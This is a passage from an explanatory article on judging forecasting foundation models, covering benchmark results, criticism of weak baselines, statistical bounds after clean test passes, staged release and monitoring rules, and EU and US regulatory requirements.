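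Chronos-2 with covariates had the lowest median error overall, 0.472. It led in only three of the nine categories, but its error was never more than 7% above the best in any category, so a buyer who chose it from the overall ranking alone would have lost little accuracy. The type of data mattered far more than the choice among good models. Obermeier and colleagues used each series' spectral entropy to compute an index of its predictability, and this index had a correlation of about 0.80 with accuracy for both Chronos-2 and TiRex-2. A buyer can compute such an index before testing any model, though a high value does not guarantee a good forecast.

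For balancing services, which keep supply and demand equal from minute to minute, the typical error was more than twice the average size of the values. FETS includes no seasonal naive forecast, so its results don't show whether any of the models would be worth using there.

How a buyer sets up a model can matter more than which one they choose. Covariates reduced Chronos-2's error on wind and solar power by 38%, but nearly tripled TimesFM's error on national and industrial load, from 0.037 to 0.106. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on general data, removing covariates or related series usually reduced the error or left it about the same. Fine-tuned Chronos-2 came first in 18% of individual FETS tests, more often than any other entry. But its median error was 0.599, higher than the unaltered model had with covariates (0.472) or without them (0.573).

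*Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* used data from a 2014 forecasting contest to compare four pretrained forecasters with methods built for one task. The best of the four, Toto-1.0, would have finished eighth. The dataset is well known, so some of the models may have trained on it, which should have helped them.

The researchers then tested the models on prices from 2025, which are newer than most of the models' disclosed training data. In the table, CING-LEAR is a specialist method for electricity prices, and the relative errors are calculated from the study's mean absolute errors.

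| Method | Relative error, 2025 prices |
|---|---|
| Average of Chronos-2 and CING-LEAR | 0.68 |
| Chronos-2 with covariates | 0.71 |
| CING-LEAR | 0.73 |
| TabPFN-TS with covariates | 0.78 |
| Auto-ARIMA | 0.80 |
| Chronos-2 without covariates | 0.81 |
| Toto-1.0 with covariates | 0.85 |
| TimesFM-2.5 with covariates | 0.86 |

Chronos-2 also ranks first of these four pretrained forecasters on fev-bench, but TimesFM-2.5 ranks second there and last on the 2025 prices. The other three models were close together on fev-bench, so the change in their order is not surprising. Toto-1.0 fell from first of the four on the 2014 data to third on the 2025 data. Leakage might explain that drop, but the two markets also differ.

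Averaging the forecasts of Chronos-2 and CING-LEAR gave an error 4% lower than Chronos-2 alone. The researchers chose these two models after seeing their results on the same data, so the gain could be smaller in another year. The result still suggests that a company with a good specialist model should test combining it with another model before replacing it.

A large gap between two models in a general suite therefore seems to be a useful guide to which will do better on energy data, but a small gap does not. Neither study included the newer TimesFM-3. Zhang and colleagues cite a position paper by Syed, Ahamed and Wasi (2026) that calls for separate suites for each domain. FETS supports this but also shows that a domain as broad as energy needs to be divided further. Each division leaves fewer datasets per group, which makes each group's results less certain.

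### Weak baselines and tests on one's own data

Some forecasting researchers doubt that the published gains are as large as they look. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, Hyndman (2026), a statistician and textbook author, accepts that pretrained models make forecasting easier, especially for organizations without statisticians, but sees no general gain in accuracy yet. Hyndman draws on a 2024 article by Christoph Bergmeir, who found that the published results often did not support the claims about these models. Many papers compared them with poorly tuned classical methods, or left out the combinations of classical methods that are hardest to beat.

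Results from the suites answer part of this criticism. On fev-bench, Chronos-2's error is about a third lower than that of a combination of statistical methods. The tree models on fev-bench are a weaker test because, according to Obermeier and colleagues, they were run without covariates. FETS gave the trees covariates, chose their inputs automatically and tried 250 settings for each quantile, but Chronos-2's overall median error was still 23% lower than XGBoost's. The lead also remained when Obermeier and colleagues kept only the datasets least likely to have leaked into training.

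Other results support the critics. On the 2025 electricity prices, Auto-ARIMA had a lower average error than all four pretrained forecasters without covariates, and Chronos-2 with covariates beat the specialist method by only 2%. Simple statistical methods also won on most of the contest datasets in the experiment with Amazon's private sales data. The best pretrained forecasters now beat more than just weak methods, but their lead over a strong one can be small or absent.

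Hyndman also argues that public leaderboards are poor guides to how models perform in use. Besides the problems of leakage and averaging, they rarely report how long a model takes to run, what it costs or how well it handles missing data. Hyndman advises users to run a rolling-origin backtest on their own data and to weigh accuracy against total cost.

The earlier calculation of how many bagels to bake also shows what a gain in accuracy may be worth. Even at the best stock level, uncertainty about demand costs the shop about $15.50 a day. This cost is proportional to the standard deviation of demand around the forecast, so a model that reduces the standard deviation by 3% saves about 47 cents a day, or $170 a year. A 20% reduction would save about $1,130 a year. The smaller gain would not justify much spending by a single shop, but it might for a chain of 500.

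Suites remain useful for deciding which models to try. A buyer could take the top three from a suite that resembles the intended use, add a well-tuned classical method and the current system, and backtest all five on its own data. Local tests matter because a model's accuracy can vary widely between users, as hospitals found with the Epic Sepsis Model. But a backtest covers only what has already happened to that user. A bakery that has never had a competitor nearby would need altered data, or records from other shops, to test how well a model would forecast after one opened.

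### What a clean pass proves

Suppose a tester defines failure in advance, for example as a larger error than the seasonal naive forecast's, and a model then passes on all 50 datasets in a suite. Let p be the share of all possible datasets on which the model would fail. If the 50 datasets are independent and representative, the probability of no failures is (1 − p)^50.

To find the largest plausible p, set this probability to 5%:

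(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model passes all 50 tests, the upper limit on its true failure rate is 5.8%, because at any higher rate it would pass them all less than 5% of the time. A developer with 1,000 customers could therefore still have about 58 whose data break the model.

| Independent datasets without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
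| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The approximation 3/n is close for all but the smallest suites. A single failure among 50 datasets raises the upper bound from 5.8% to 9.1%.

Real datasets overlap, and even a small overlap can raise the bound substantially. By the formula for correlated datasets, 50 datasets with a correlation of 0.08 between every pair count as about 10 independent ones, which raises the bound to 26%. This is approximate because the formula describes averages rather than failures. FETS counts each combination of a data source and a forecast target as one dataset, and California's grid operator alone supplies data in four of FETS's nine categories. If each of the roughly 22 sources counted once, the bound after a clean pass would be 13% instead of 5.4%.

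The bound also assumes that the tester chose the model before seeing the results. A model that fails on 5.8% of datasets has a 5% chance of passing all 50 tests. If a buyer tests ten such models independently, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. A buyer who picks one that passed should test it again on new datasets.

Representativeness is harder to check than independence. If the suite has no data on slow-selling spare parts, even 299 clean passes give no bound for a warehouse full of them. The bound also doesn't cover changes after the data were collected. It applies to datasets rather than days, so a model could pass on a shop's yearly average and still fail every Christmas.

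### A release rule

A model that passes every test can still fail in use, so an organization needs a plan for when it does. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a chain of 200 bakeries wants to replace its forecasting system. The chain sets the limits before it runs the backtest.

| Group | Highest relative error allowed | Backtest result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary days | 0.85 | 0.72 | Use the model |
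| Promotion days | 0.90 | 0.81 | Use the model |
| Public holidays | 1.00 | 1.25 | Use the fallback |
| Shops open for under three months | 1.00 | 0.94 | Use the model |

Holidays are rare, so the model's average over all days would still be well below 1, and the model would have passed if the only limit were on that average. The chain should also set limits on the error in bagels and on the forecast ranges. For example, sales should stay below the 90% quantile on 85% to 95% of days.

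The fallback should depend on as little as possible. Last week's sales will do for an ordinary day, even when the weather feed is down. For a public holiday, sales on the same holiday last year are a better fallback than sales on an ordinary day a week earlier. The chain should test the fallback on the same groups as the model.

Next, the new model runs beside the old system for eight weeks. It makes a forecast every evening, but the shops still use the old system's forecasts to place their orders. This trial tests things a backtest can miss, such as whether the data arrive on time. After that, perhaps ten shops start using the new forecasts for their orders, while similar shops keep using the old ones. Software engineers call this kind of limited release a canary release.

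The second trial is necessary because forecasts can change the data. Suppose customers want 560 bagels, but the shop bakes 500 because the forecast was too low. The till then records 500 sales, and the forecast looks perfect. A model that learns from these records will keep forecasting too few. The chain therefore has to record when each shop sells out, and compare waste, lost sales and forecast errors between the two groups of shops.

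Monitoring continues after the full release. One possible rule returns a shop to the fallback when the model has done worse than the fallback for two weeks in a row. Suppose a sound model does worse than the fallback in 10% of weeks, independently from week to week. The rule then raises a false alarm about once every 110 weeks, compared with once every 10 weeks for a rule that reacts to a single bad week. If a broken model does worse than the fallback in 80% of weeks, the rule takes about 2.8 weeks on average to react. A shop that can't tolerate nearly three weeks of bad forecasts needs a faster rule for very large errors.

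A bank may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults, and so whether its model's forecast was right. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that engineers who face such delays often watch for changes in the model's inputs, though these are only weakly related to losses in accuracy. Engineers can also estimate accuracy before the outcomes arrive, but the estimate depends on why the inputs changed.

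Leest and colleagues show this with a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. In one simulation, customers really listened less. In another, a database fault recorded zero activity for half of them. The researchers compared two ways of estimating the model's accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method's assumption | Error when customers changed | Error when records were faulty |
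|---|---|---|
| The customers changed | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| The records changed | 0.41 | 0.05 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption was right. Leest and colleagues propose tracking faults in the data pipeline separately and reproducing both kinds of change on older data with known outcomes. In experiments with simulated faults, this generally gave better estimates. A simpler check for a forecaster with a 12-month horizon is to score the first month of each forecast after one month. That gives an early warning, although errors at one month may be a poor predictor of errors at twelve.

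### What official rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, keep performance consistent throughout the system's life and state its accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup plans. If it keeps learning after release, its developers must deal with feedback loops, such as when a low forecast limits the sales that the system later learns from.

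Article 15 does not set a numerical limit or specify a test suite. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. A developer could therefore comply at very different levels of accuracy, depending on what counts as appropriate for the use.

These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, set the start date at 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

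Many forecasting models will probably fall outside the high-risk rules. Under the regulation, some systems count as high-risk only if they are safety components, which excludes systems meant solely to improve performance or the efficiency of a service. A bakery's sales forecast is therefore unlikely to count as high-risk. An electricity forecast might, if its developer intends it to prevent dangerous failures rather than to save money.

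American bank regulators give more detailed but less forceful guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other agencies in April 2026, replaced guidance from 2011 and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes testing models on data from outside the development sample and from other periods, and says validation generally comes before first use. A bank that has to use a model sooner should consider limiting that use or watching the results more closely. Once the model is in use, the bank compares forecasts with outcomes and considers adjusting or rebuilding the model if it falls short of thresholds the bank has set.

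The guidance applies the same principles to models from outside suppliers, even when the supplier withholds the code or training data. A bank that buys a pretrained forecaster is still expected to understand its performance and keep checking that it suits the purpose. But the Federal Reserve says that the guidance is not enforceable and that supervisors will not criticize banks merely for departing from it, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it probably doesn't cover the coding agent in TimeRSI, though it might cover the unchanged TimesFM-3 model that TimeRSI contains.
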